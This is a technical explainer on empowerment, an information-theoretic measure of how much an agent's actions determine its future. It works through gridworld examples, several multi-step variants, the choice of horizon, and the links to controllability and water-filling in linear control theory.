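# Measuring empowerment and controllability in AI agents over one step and many steps

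## What empowerment measures

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. An agent whose actions make no perceptible difference has zero empowerment, while one that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits. The calculation doesn't use a goal or score, so the same definition applies to a bacterium, a robot or a program that browses the web.

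Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in 2005. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* looked for a quantity that almost any creature would do well to increase, whatever its needs. One of its models was the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves does better, other things being equal. *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, explained that counting available actions is not enough, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. The definition of empowerment therefore comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, which handles both complications and which engineers use to calculate how much a noisy line can carry.

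### The loop between agent and environment

At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′. This move can be random, so transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) describe how likely each next state is given the current state and action. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. A sensor reports all or part of the state to the agent. The reading influences the agent's next action, which in turn influences the next state.

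Empowerment concerns the part of this loop that runs from an action, through the environment, to a later sensor reading. To isolate that part, we cut the link from readings to actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to taking out the agent's controller and studying the empty shell. The shell has certain actuators and sensors and is in a certain place, but someone could control it in any way.

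### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A variable with ten equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

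I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once you know X. Suppose a person sets a lamp switch to on and off equally often. If the lamp always matches the switch, the switch carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information about the lamp. If the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, the switch carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between an input and an output over all ways of choosing the input:

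C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

In the obedient lamp example, a person who leaves the switch on nine times in ten sends only 0.47 bits through it, because an observer could usually guess the lamp's state without looking. Leaving it on and off equally often sends 1 bit, which is the most any pattern of use can send, so the capacity is 1 bit.

Mutual information depends on both the channel and how somebody uses it, whereas capacity depends on the channel alone. Klyubin and colleagues add that mutual information is symmetric and has no causal direction, while capacity assumes full control of the input. *Empowerment*, a later survey of work on the measure by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), therefore requires channel probabilities that describe what happens when somebody intervenes to set the action. Observed correlations can mislead. Umbrellas and rain have high mutual information, but an experimenter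 who handed out umbrellas at random would find that they had no effect on the rain.

### Empowerment over one step

Now let the action be the input and the next state, as the sensor reports it, be the output. The one-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of that channel:

E(s) = max over p(a|s) of I(A; S′|s).

Replacing A with a sequence of actions extends the formula to longer horizons. Capital letters mark variables whose values are not fixed, and the lowercase s marks a given state. Omitting s gives a different quantity. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its actions share a lot of information with the room it is in, but I(A; S′|s) is close to zero because it always takes the same action within each room.

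The mutual information inside the maximum breaks down in two ways, which always give the same number:

I(A; S′|s) = H(S′|s) − H(S′|A,s)

I(A; S′|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S′,s)

In the upper line, H(S′|s) is large when many different next states can follow, and H(S′|A,s) is large when the result of a given action is hard to predict. An agent that receives this difference as a reward is therefore rewarded for having many possible next states and penalised when its actions don't determine which one follows. In the lower line, H(A|s) is large when the agent varies its actions, and H(A|S′,s) is large when the action is hard to infer from the next state. Varying its actions therefore earns the agent a reward only to the extent that the next state shows which action it took.

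Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and has a sensor that reports its position. Moving into a wall leaves it in place. In a cell with four open neighbours, taking each action a quarter of the time makes each neighbour equally likely, so H(S′|s) is 2 bits. The action determines the next position, so H(S′|A,s) is 0 and the empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the four actions leave the agent in place, so there are three possible results and the empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. In a cell with walls on all sides, every action has the same result, so the empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

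| Walls around the cell | Distinct results | Empowerment | Mutual information if the agent takes all four actions equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| One | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Three | 2 | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Four | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A single wall does not lower empowerment here, because bumping into it lets the agent stay put, which it cannot do in the open. Klyubin and colleagues gave their agent a fifth action, doing nothing. An open cell is then worth log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits, and each adjacent wall lowers that value. In their ten-by-ten maze, one-step values ranged from 1 bit in the dead ends to 2.32 bits.

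All the empowerment values in the table are logarithms of a count, and this holds in any deterministic world with finitely many states. Salge and colleagues give the derivation. Each action has exactly one result, so H(S′|A,s) is zero under every policy, and empowerment is simply the largest H(S′|s) that any policy can achieve. Entropy over N outcomes is greatest, at log₂ N, when all N are equally likely. The agent can always arrange that by picking one action for each outcome and choosing evenly among those actions. So

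E(s) = log₂ N,

where N is the number of distinguishable states within reach. Spare actions add nothing. An agent with a hundred actions that all look the same afterwards has no control at all, in an example from the first 2005 paper.

Counting reachable states is not enough when the outcomes of actions are random. On a floor so slippery that any action sends the agent to one of its four neighbours with equal probability, H(S′|s) is 2 bits, but so is H(S′|A,s), and the empowerment is zero. Empowerment is also zero in the walled cell, even though the agent there never moves and the agent on the slippery floor moves at every step. When outcomes are neither deterministic nor completely random, the best mix of actions is usually not obvious, and an iterative algorithm has to find it.

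### Potential and effective empowerment

In the corner, an agent that takes all four actions equally often moves into a wall half the time, so it achieves 1.5 bits when the state allows 1.58. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the larger figure potential empowerment and the smaller one effective empowerment, and credit the distinction to earlier work by Capdepuy. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular way of acting produces. Potential empowerment is the capacity, the most that any way of acting could produce from that state, so effective empowerment can never exceed it. Their illustration is a hiker standing on a peak with trails leading down on every side. The hiker's potential empowerment is high because of where they stand, while their effective empowerment comes from taking different trails on different occasions.

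Belikov's "on-policy" empowerment and what others call "actual" or "actualized" empowerment all mean roughly the same thing as effective empowerment. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, note a deeper disagreement about whether the input to the channel should be the next action, a whole sequence of actions, or a choice among policies that react to what happens. The distinction between potential and effective empowerment applies to any of these inputs.

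Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the maximising policy in the definition is a device for scoring the state. The agent need never follow that policy, so the maximum should not be read as a forecast of behaviour. Belikov remarks that an agent cannot literally "maximise its empowerment", because the potential value of a state is already a maximum. The agent can, however, go to states where the value is higher, or act so as to use more of what its present state offers.

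Effective empowerment can be zero even when potential empowerment is high. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has H(A|s) = 0, so its effective empowerment there is zero, however large the consequences of that action. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Polani, in which a footballer with the ball has high potential empowerment over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, the wish to score leaves the player only one option, so effective empowerment falls. Low effective empowerment can therefore result from either helplessness or a clear goal, and the value alone is not enough to tell which. This matters for agents built on language models, because *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates their effective empowerment, averaged over the states that the agent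 meets under its own policy.

### What the environment permits, what the agent believes and what it can do

The definition requires transition probabilities, which can come from the environment or from the agent's beliefs. Using the environment's true probabilities gives what Wilson and colleagues call objective empowerment, the control that the environment permits. Using the agent's beliefs gives subjective empowerment, the control that the agent thinks it has. Someone who believes a working light switch is dead has an objective empowerment of 1 bit over the lamp and a subjective empowerment of zero. Wilson and colleagues also describe "true" empowerment, which is what the agent can in fact do, given both its mistaken beliefs and the preferences that rule out some of its actions. They don't define it operationally, which is a real gap because true empowerment is probably what most people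 mean when they ask how much control an agent has.

Wilson and colleagues' worked example is a small T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, assigned at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters either arm, it gets the same observation forever, whatever it does. They gave the agent correct beliefs about these rules, so that the subjective and objective values coincide, and computed its potential empowerment at three points.

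Empowerment is 1 bit at the start. The agent has three actions, but left and right both lead to cheese or shock with equal probability, so they count as one action and going to the cue counts as the other. Inside an arm, empowerment is 0. After a visit to the cue, it is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, because all three actions now lead to different, predictable observations. The effective value is 0 throughout for an agent that likes cheese, because it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese.

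The rise from 1 bit to 1.58 comes entirely from what the agent learns by reading the cue, since the cheese does not move. An observer who knew the cheese's position from the outset would have calculated 1.58 bits for the starting point as well. Salge and colleagues report the general rule, which Capdepuy proved, that average empowerment is at least as high when calculated with full knowledge of the state as with partial knowledge, and at least as high with partial knowledge as with none. Klyubin and colleagues described this contrast in 2008 using the words "objective", meaning access to the full state, and "subjective", meaning access only to the agent's own sensor history. Wilson and colleagues use the same words for a different distinction.

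### Dependence on the sensor

Whether two actions have the same result depends on which variables one looks at. In the second 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues compare turning a page with the left hand and with the right. The results are the same if the sensor registers only the visible page, but differ if it also registers the feel of the hands. They chose to include only what the agent itself can perceive. A neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result, even indirectly.

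An experiment with a box shows how much the choice of sensor can matter. On an open grid, an agent with the five actions described earlier can finish in any of 61 cells after five moves, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, from every starting point. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push. When the sensor reported only the agent's position, the value stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. When the sensor also reported the box's position, the value rose to as much as 7.79 bits for starting points near the box, because the agent could distinguish more of the results of its actions, even though it had gained no new abilities. When the box could not be moved, adding its position to the sensor did not change the value, because the agent had no influence over it.

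A richer sensor can also make the measure useless. The usual software version of the T-maze reports position, reward and context separately, in 24 combinations. Wilson and colleagues found that every action then leads to a distinct set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the first step and the measure no longer shows the benefit of reading the cue. Irrelevant variables add bits just as relevant ones do. A proof in *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) uses an agent that can set an m-bit distractor variable at will but never observes the unrelated variable of interest. The agent has m bits of empowerment over the distractor. In a companion case, an agent observes the variable of interest perfectly but has zero empowerment because its actions have no effect.

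The usual remedy is to pick the variables by hand. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) builds the choice into the formula with a matrix that selects which components of the state reach the sensor. Ji and colleagues restrict the measure to the agent's inventory in Crafter, a survival game of gathering, crafting and fighting. If they had included health and hunger, the agent could have increased its measured empowerment by learning to make itself ill on demand. The restriction applies only to the measurement, and the agent still sees everything else when it acts. Song and colleagues depart from the 2005 approach by defining empowerment over the underlying states of the environment, to capture the agent's real influence whether or not the agent perceives it. The patient's control over the neuron would count under that definition.

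## How the choice of horizon changes the answer

Empowerment depends on when the sensor takes its reading as well as on what it reports. On the open grid described earlier, the agent with five actions has 2.32 bits of empowerment over its position one step ahead and 5.93 bits over its position five steps ahead. The number of steps is called the horizon. The usual reason for looking more than one step ahead is that two situations may begin to differ only after several actions (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*). Researchers look ahead in at least four ways, and these can rank the same two states differently.

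### Four ways of looking ahead

The most common is n-step empowerment. Its input is a sequence of n actions and its output is the state at the end:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₀,…,aₙ₋₁|s) of I(A₀,…,Aₙ₋₁; Sₙ|s).

Salge and colleagues fix the whole action sequence in advance and read the sensor only at the end, so their n-step measure is open-loop. An agent that can react along the way needs a different calculation. Each fixed sequence can be treated as a single action, so the one-step theory applies unchanged. An agent with five actions has 5ⁿ sequences of n actions, and in a deterministic world its n-step empowerment is still the logarithm of the number of distinct end states.

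Trajectory empowerment has the same input, but its output includes every state along the way:

Tₙ(s) = max over p(a₀,…,aₙ₋₁|s) of I(A₀,…,Aₙ₋₁; S₁,…,Sₙ|s).

As Belikov points out, trajectory empowerment is always at least as large as n-step empowerment, because seeing the intermediate states can't make it harder to work out which actions the agent took. On the open grid, for example, each of the 3,125 possible sequences of five actions traces a different path, so trajectory empowerment is log₂ 3,125, or 11.61 bits, about twice the 5.93 bits for the end state alone.

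Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, wanted to avoid picking a single horizon. Their discounted empowerment adds up the n-step values for every horizon up to some maximum N, with less weight on the longer ones:

D(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + … + λ^(N−1) E_N(s).

The weight λ is above 0 and at most 1, and N depends on the length of the episode. Each term has its own best mix of actions, so the total is not the capacity of any one channel. In a closed room of nine cells, a reading of the agent's position can carry at most log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, but with λ = 0.9 and a long episode, the discounted sum for the central cell approaches 31. Dividing this sum by the sum of the weights would give an average on the usual scale.

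Song and colleagues take only the current action as the input, and let the delay before the reading be random:

R(s) = Σ over k ≥ 0 of (1−γ)γᵏ I(A₀; Sₖ|s).

The delay k follows a geometric distribution, with probability (1−γ)γᵏ and an average of γ/(1−γ) steps. The average is one step for γ = 0.5, nine for γ = 0.9 and nineteen for γ = 0.95. The k = 0 term is always zero because the present state doesn't depend on an action the agent has yet to take. R is a form of effective empowerment, so it depends on the agent's policy, including what the agent does after that action.

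Ji and colleagues also use a geometric delay, but their input is a skill, a whole way of acting that the agent picks at the start, and they maximise over skills. They also read the state without recording how long the delay was. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) adopts the same definition and contrasts it with the fixed n-step version. Part of the appeal of a random delay is that a program can learn the distribution of the delayed state from single transitions. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) notes that this distribution obeys a recursion, in which the distribution from one state follows from the distributions from the states that can come next. According to *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), n-step empowerment has no such recursion, and every extra step multiplies the number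 of action sequences by the number of actions.

The amount of information can depend heavily on whether the observer knows the delay. Suppose an action switches an idle machine into state A or state B, with equal probability, and the machine then alternates between the two by itself. An observer who knows the delay can work out which state came first, so the formula for R gives 0.9 bits when γ = 0.9. An observer who doesn't know the delay and finds the machine in state A can hardly tell whether it started there, because odd and even delays are almost equally likely. The information is then less than 0.002 bits.

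### Joint effects that one-step values miss

Belikov gives an example in which one-step empowerment fails completely. An agent takes two actions in a row, each either 0 or 1. The sensor shows 0 before the first action and 0 after it, whichever action the agent took. After the second action, it shows the exclusive-or of the two actions, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| First action | Second action | Reading after first action | Reading after second action |
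|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let the agent choose each action by tossing a fair coin. The first action makes no visible difference, so I(A₀; S₁|s₀) = 0. The second also appears to do nothing. Whether it is 0 or 1, the final reading comes out as 0 half the time and 1 half the time, because it depends equally on a first action that the sensor never showed. So I(A₁; S₂|S₁) = 0. But the two actions together settle the final reading completely:

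I(A₀,A₁; S₂|s₀) = H(S₂|s₀) − H(S₂|A₀,A₁,s₀) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Two-step empowerment is 1 bit, but the one-step values add up to 0 bits. Measuring the effect of a single action two steps later, I(A₀; S₂|s₀), also gives zero. R is therefore zero for every γ when computed from these single-action values.

The chain rule for mutual information shows where the missing bit is:

I(A₀,A₁; S₂|s₀) = I(A₀; S₂|s₀) + I(A₁; S₂|A₀,s₀) = 0 + 1.

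The second action provides a full bit of information to an observer who remembers the first. Belikov therefore observes that an agent with memory can detect the joint effect of the two actions, provided that the model inferring its actions has the same memory.

The zeros also depend on the sensor. The environment has to store the first action to compute the exclusive-or later. If the sensor showed that stored value, one-step empowerment would be 1 bit at each step, for a total of 2 bits. If the environment then discarded the stored value and kept only the exclusive-or, two-step empowerment would still be 1 bit, because the final state would show whether the actions matched but not what they were. The sum of one-step values is therefore lower than two-step empowerment when the sensor hides the stored value, and higher when the sensor shows it.

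This second result is an instance of a general rule. Suppose the sensor reports the full state, meaning everything about the present that affects what happens next. Then

Eₙ(s) ≤ Tₙ(s) ≤ the expected sum of the one-step empowerments of the n states in which the agent acts.

The expectation is over the paths produced by the mix of actions that maximises Tₙ. The chain rule splits the information about a path into one term for each step. Each term is the information one action gives about the next state, and it can't exceed the one-step empowerment of the state in which the agent takes that action. On the open grid, the sum over five steps is 5 × 2.32 = 11.61 bits, which equals the trajectory value and is far above the end-state value of 5.93 bits.

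With a full view of the state, the sum of one-step values may overestimate the value for the whole sequence but never underestimates it. A single one-step value, however, can be much lower than the value for a sequence. On the grid, one action gives a choice of five cells, and five actions give a choice of 61.

### Effects that fade

A one-step measure can also be too high, because it treats an effect that vanishes immediately just like one that lasts. Suppose again that the sensor reports the full state, and that the agent's policy depends only on the current state. Then the first action can affect the later future only by way of the next state:

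A₀ → S₁ → S₂ → … → Sₖ.

The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, applies to any chain like this. Each link can lose information about the start but can't add any. To derive it here, expand the information that A₀ gives about S₁ and Sₖ together in two ways:

I(A₀; S₁,Sₖ|s) = I(A₀; S₁|s) + I(A₀; Sₖ|S₁,s)

I(A₀; S₁,Sₖ|s) = I(A₀; Sₖ|s) + I(A₀; S₁|Sₖ,s)

The term I(A₀; Sₖ|S₁,s) is zero, because for anyone who already knows S₁ the original action is no further help in predicting what follows. Therefore

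I(A₀; Sₖ|s) = I(A₀; S₁|s) − I(A₀; S₁|Sₖ,s) ≤ I(A₀; S₁|s).

The subtracted term is the information about the action that was in the next state but is lost by step k. The same argument applies from each step to the next, so the information a single action provides about the state can only stay the same or fall as the delay grows. R(s) is therefore at most γ times the one-step value under the same policy.

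For example, one switch turns on a lamp that goes out a step later, and another permanently locks a door either open or shut. If the agent uses both positions of each switch equally often, each switch scores 1 bit over one step. With γ = 0.9, R is 0.09 bits for the lamp and 0.9 bits for the door. The one-step figure therefore overstates the lasting influence of the lamp switch.

The inequality is guaranteed only when all of its conditions hold. If the sensor is partial, the measured information about an action can increase over time. For example, an agent's decision whether to schedule an email for tomorrow may change nothing on today's screen, so the next reading carries 0 bits about the decision, while a reading when the email arrives carries 1 bit. The inequality can also fail if the agent has a memory outside the measured state. An agent might make one of two gestures at random, remember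 which one it made, and then open the left or right door to match. The gesture leaves no trace in the room, but it carries 1 bit about which door is open later. This exception matters for language-model agents because the policies that Song and colleagues study depend on a prompt that may include memories and earlier reasoning. Counting the prompt as part of the state would restore the inequality, but if the prompt logs every action, even actions that do nothing outside the log change the next state.

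The last condition is that the input is a single action. Under full observation, a longer horizon can raise the value only if the input includes more actions. R's input is always a single action, so a larger γ gives more weight to lasting effects but does not measure what several actions could achieve together.

### Horizons that are too short or too long

Salge and colleagues observe that an agent locked in a room with walls just one step away has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. Looking further ahead separates the two, but eventually creates a different problem. Take a room of three by three cells and an agent that can move in four directions or stay put:

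| Horizon | Centre of the room | Corner of the room | Open field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 2 steps | 3.17 bits | 2.58 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 5 steps | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | 5.93 bits |

At one step, the centre of the room scores the same as the open field. At five steps, the room scores clearly lower than the field, but its centre and corners now score the same because the agent can get from any cell in the room to any other within four steps.

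The ten-by-ten maze described earlier behaves the same way. Its five-step values run from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 and 46 reachable cells, so the map clearly separates dead ends from junctions. Salge and colleagues point out that with about 100 steps, the agent could reach every square from every other. Its empowerment would be log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere, so an agent that moves towards higher empowerment would have no reason to go anywhere. Schneider and colleagues calculated maps of their own grid for horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and the 32-step map was already mostly uniform.

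Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful that they could take a meaningful part in a war only through limited human fighters. It can happen whenever there are far more action sequences than sensor states, or the reverse. In the maze, the number of cells limits empowerment. In the opposite case, a sensor that recorded every past action would give every sequence a distinguishable result, and the map would be flat at log₂ 5ⁿ bits. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) rules out this second case by defining the output of n-step empowerment as the final sensor reading, without a copy of the actions.

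Over a long horizon, every cell in the maze has the same empowerment, because the agent can undo any move and can wait if it arrives early. Differences remain when some moves can't be undone. Suppose a world has 90 floor cells and a pit of ten more, and the agent can climb down into the pit but not back up. Over a long enough horizon, the agent can reach all 100 cells from anywhere on the floor, so each floor cell has an empowerment of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. From the pit it can reach only ten cells, so each pit cell has an empowerment of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Long-horizon empowerment is therefore a poor guide to where to stand in a maze, but quite a good way to detect permanent losses of control.

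Empowerment measured over a short horizon sometimes reflects the structure of the world beyond it. Salge and colleagues report that cells with higher n-step empowerment in the original maze tended to have a shorter average distance to all the other cells, including those beyond the horizon. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv found a similar correlation in 2008 for random networks and for a grid with a pushable box. But the correlation did not hold for starting points so far from the box that the agent couldn't reach it within the horizon. Local values can substitute for global ones only if the rest of the world resembles the part within reach, and the agent can't check this from the values alone.

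Weighting several horizons makes the choice of horizon less important but doesn't remove it. In the nine-cell room, discounted empowerment with λ = 0.9 puts the centre 1.40 bits above a corner however long the episode lasts, provided it includes horizons of one to three steps. Horizons of four steps or more add the same amount to both cells, so they don't change the difference. Schneider and colleagues present discounting as removing the need to find a suitable horizon for each environment, which seems a little generous because somebody still has to choose λ. A value close to 0 gives nearly the one-step map, and a value of 1 gives the 32-step map as much weight as the one-step map.

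The same goes for γ in the random-delay versions. Ji and colleagues mapped empowerment on a grid divided in half by a wall with a narrow door. With γ = 0.5, an average delay of one step, empowerment was highest at the door and in the centre of each half. With γ = 0.95, an average delay of nineteen steps, it was high only around the door. Their explanation is that an agent in the doorway has to commit to going left or right to reach either side quickly, so the choice makes a large difference to where it ends up. An agent in the middle of one half has plenty of choice over nearby cells but less over which half it will be in later, so each map is correct for its own timescale.

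### Control over the path

Measuring only the end state also causes a problem that no choice of n can fix. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) describes environments where n-step empowerment ranks two states equally at every horizon, even though one of them gives the agent more control over what happens before the end state.

A minimal version of their case has two black states and two red ones. The agent moves from its starting state to a black state of its choice, then to a red state, where it stays. In the "tied" world, each black state leads to only one red state, so the agent's first choice determines both states. In the "free" world, each black state leads to both red states, so the agent gets a second choice. If there is one reward on the left black state and another on the right red state, an agent in the free world can collect both, but an agent in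 the tied world can collect only one, because the left black state leads only to the left red state.

End-state empowerment can't detect this. At every horizon the agent can be in either of two states, so the value is 1 bit in both worlds. The other measures give the following values at the starting state, with λ and γ both 0.9, an unlimited episode, and an agent that chooses evenly wherever R requires a policy:

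| Measure | Tied world | Free world |
|---|---|---|
| n-step empowerment, any n | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Discounted empowerment | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Skills and a state at a random time | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| R, for the first action only | 0.9 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Trajectory empowerment, n ≥ 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Discounting doesn't help, because applying the same weights to equal numbers gives equal sums. The random-time version that Ji and colleagues use doesn't help either, because a single reading, whenever it is taken, shows either the black state or the red one, never the combination.

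R ranks the two worlds the wrong way round, so anyone who used it to compare the starting states would conclude that having a second choice reduces the agent's control. In the tied world, the first action determines every later state, whereas in the free world its effect lasts only one step because the agent's next choice overrides it. Averaging R over all the states the agent visits would also count the second choice, for which R is 0.9 bits in the free world and zero in the tied world.

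Trajectory empowerment corrects the ranking. The tied world has two possible paths and the free one has four, so the values are 1 bit and 2 bits. It also keeps positions distinguishable as the horizon grows. In the nine-cell room, five-step trajectory empowerment is 10.23 bits at the centre and 9.23 bits at a corner, and the centre stays about 1 bit ahead at every longer horizon.

Turner and colleagues also describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even. In the simplest case, the agent moves from a hub to one of two side rooms and must then return to the hub. When n is 1, the agent can end up in either room, so the hub's empowerment is 1 bit. When n is 2, the agent can only end up back at the hub, so the empowerment is 0. The value keeps alternating as n grows, so it never settles on a long-run value. Trajectory empowerment doesn't alternate. It is 1 bit for one or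 two steps, 2 bits for three or four, and so on. Because it grows without limit, it has a long-run value only when divided by n, which gives half a bit per step.

That growth points to the main weakness of trajectory empowerment. It counts every difference between paths, however trivial. Over 20 steps, an agent in the open field has 46.4 bits of trajectory empowerment, and an agent at the centre of the locked nine-cell room has 39.3. The confined agent scores 85 per cent as much as the free one because there are so many ways to pace around a small room. Its end-state empowerment is 3.17 bits, compared with 9.72 for the free agent, which fits much better with the ordinary idea that the confined agent has far less control.

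Turner and colleagues suggest a variant that avoids some of this. It measures the capacity from the agent's actions to the paths that stationary policies produce, which in their paper are policies that always take the same action in the same state. The free world still scores 2 bits and the tied world 1. The hub now scores 1 bit at every horizon, because an agent that picks the left room once must pick it every time. Pacing also adds less to the score, since an agent that has to repeat its choice on every return to a cell soon either stops or goes round in a loop. However, the measure leaves out most real agents' ability to do something different the second time. Turner and colleagues did not develop the idea further, as they preferred to define power by how well an agent could achieve a range of goals.

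## Controllability in control theory and how empowerment extends it

The examples so far have had discrete cells and readings, but a vehicle or a robot arm has positions and speeds that vary continuously. Control engineers call a system controllable if inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as a generalisation of controllability combined with observability, which is how much the sensors reveal about the state. Control theory usually expresses controllability and observability as a number of dimensions, whereas empowerment is a number of bits. For linear systems, one can calculate the dimensions and the bits exactly and compare them.

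### The rank test

A linear system follows the rule

s′ = As + Ba.

The state s is a list of d numbers. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the action enters. Applying the rule n times gives

sₙ = Aⁿs₀ + Aⁿ⁻¹Ba₀ + … + ABaₙ₋₂ + Baₙ₋₁.

The first term is where the system would drift without any input. The rest is a weighted sum of the columns of the matrix

[B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B],

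and the agent chooses the weights. It can therefore reach every state in n steps exactly when these columns span all d dimensions, which means that the matrix has rank d. Going beyond d steps never raises the rank, so engineers run the test with n = d.

Take an object on a line with position x and velocity v, where the action changes the velocity:

x′ = x + v, v′ = v + a.

Here B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1). B alone has rank 1, because the agent's action does not affect the position after one step. B and AB together have rank 2, so the system is controllable, but only over two or more steps. *Centrality measures and the role of non-normality for network control energy reduction* (2018) notes that a system can fail the test just because the horizon is too short, which is peculiar to discrete time.

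If the object starts at rest at position 0, its state after two steps is (a₀, a₀ + a₁). To put it at position 1 and at rest, the agent pushes with a₀ = 1 and then brakes with a₁ = −1. The test doesn't show whether the object can stay at a target state. For example, the agent can also get the object to position 1 with velocity 1, but the object will have moved past that position one step later.

### The Gramian and the cost of each direction

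The rank test gives a yes or no answer, regardless of how large the required actions are. To measure how hard a state is to reach, engineers add up the squares of the actions and call the total energy. Reaching position 1 at rest takes 1² + (−1)² = 2 units of energy, while reaching position 1 with velocity 1 takes 1 unit, because the agent doesn't have to brake.

The controllability Gramian contains all these costs. It is the rank-test matrix multiplied by its own transpose:

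W = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + … + Aⁿ⁻¹BBᵀ(Aᵀ)ⁿ⁻¹.

If W has full rank, the least energy that takes the system from the origin to a state s is sᵀW⁻¹s. Moving one unit from the origin along an eigenvector of W takes at least 1 divided by its eigenvalue, so directions with larger eigenvalues require less energy.

For two steps of the example, W has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its eigenvalues are 2.62 and 0.38. One unit in the easiest direction is position 0.53 with velocity 0.85, and reaching it takes an energy of 0.38. One unit in the hardest direction is position 0.85 with velocity −0.53, and reaching it takes 2.62. That state is ahead of the start but moving backwards, so the agent has to push forwards and then push back even harder. With a third step, the energy needed to go one unit in the hardest direction falls to 1.19.

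A system can pass the rank test but need so much energy to control that the result is almost meaningless. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) gives an example of a network that is controllable from a single node, but the energy needed grows exponentially with the number of nodes. *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks* (2015) describes such systems as controllable in theory but not in practice.

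### From energy to bits

The Gramian has no noise in it, so it can't tell whether a sensor would notice the movement that the agent has paid for. To calculate empowerment, put the n actions into one long vector a, and let G be the rank-test matrix with its columns in the same order as the actions. The sensor then reports

y = Ga + z,

where z is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 on each reading. The drift term is missing because it is a known constant, which doesn't affect the information. The agent also has a power limit P, meaning that its squared actions, summed over all n steps, can't exceed P on average. Without noise or without a limit on the actions, the capacity could be infinite.

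The best inputs for this kind of channel are Gaussian. If the actions have covariance matrix Q, the readings carry

½ log₂ det(Id + GQGᵀ)

bits about them, where Id is the identity matrix.

After one step of the example, the position reading is pure noise, so it carries 0 bits about the action. The velocity reading is a₀ plus noise, and it carries ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits if a₀ has variance 1.

After two steps, G has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). If the two actions are independent and each has variance 1, the matrix inside the determinant has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Its determinant is 5, so the two readings together carry ½ log₂ 5, or about 1.16 bits. Separately, the position reading carries 0.5 bits and the velocity reading carries 0.79. These add up to more than 1.16 because both readings depend on a₀.

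Independent actions are not the best choice. To find the capacity, one splits G into a rotation of the inputs, a set of stretches and a rotation of the outputs, which mathematicians call a singular value decomposition. Rotations change neither the total power nor the unit noise, so the channel is equivalent to separate channels that don't interfere with each other. If channel i stretches its input by a factor gᵢ and receives power pᵢ, the total is

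Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ²pᵢ), with Σ pᵢ = P.

The squares gᵢ² are the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gramian. A little more power in channel i adds information in proportion to 1/(1/gᵢ² + pᵢ), so each extra unit should go wherever 1/gᵢ² + pᵢ is currently lowest. The result is

pᵢ = max(0, μ − 1/gᵢ²),

with μ chosen so that the powers add up to P. Engineers call this water-filling, since it works like pouring water into a tank with an uneven floor. The floor under channel i has height 1/gᵢ², which is exactly the energy cost of that direction in the Gramian.

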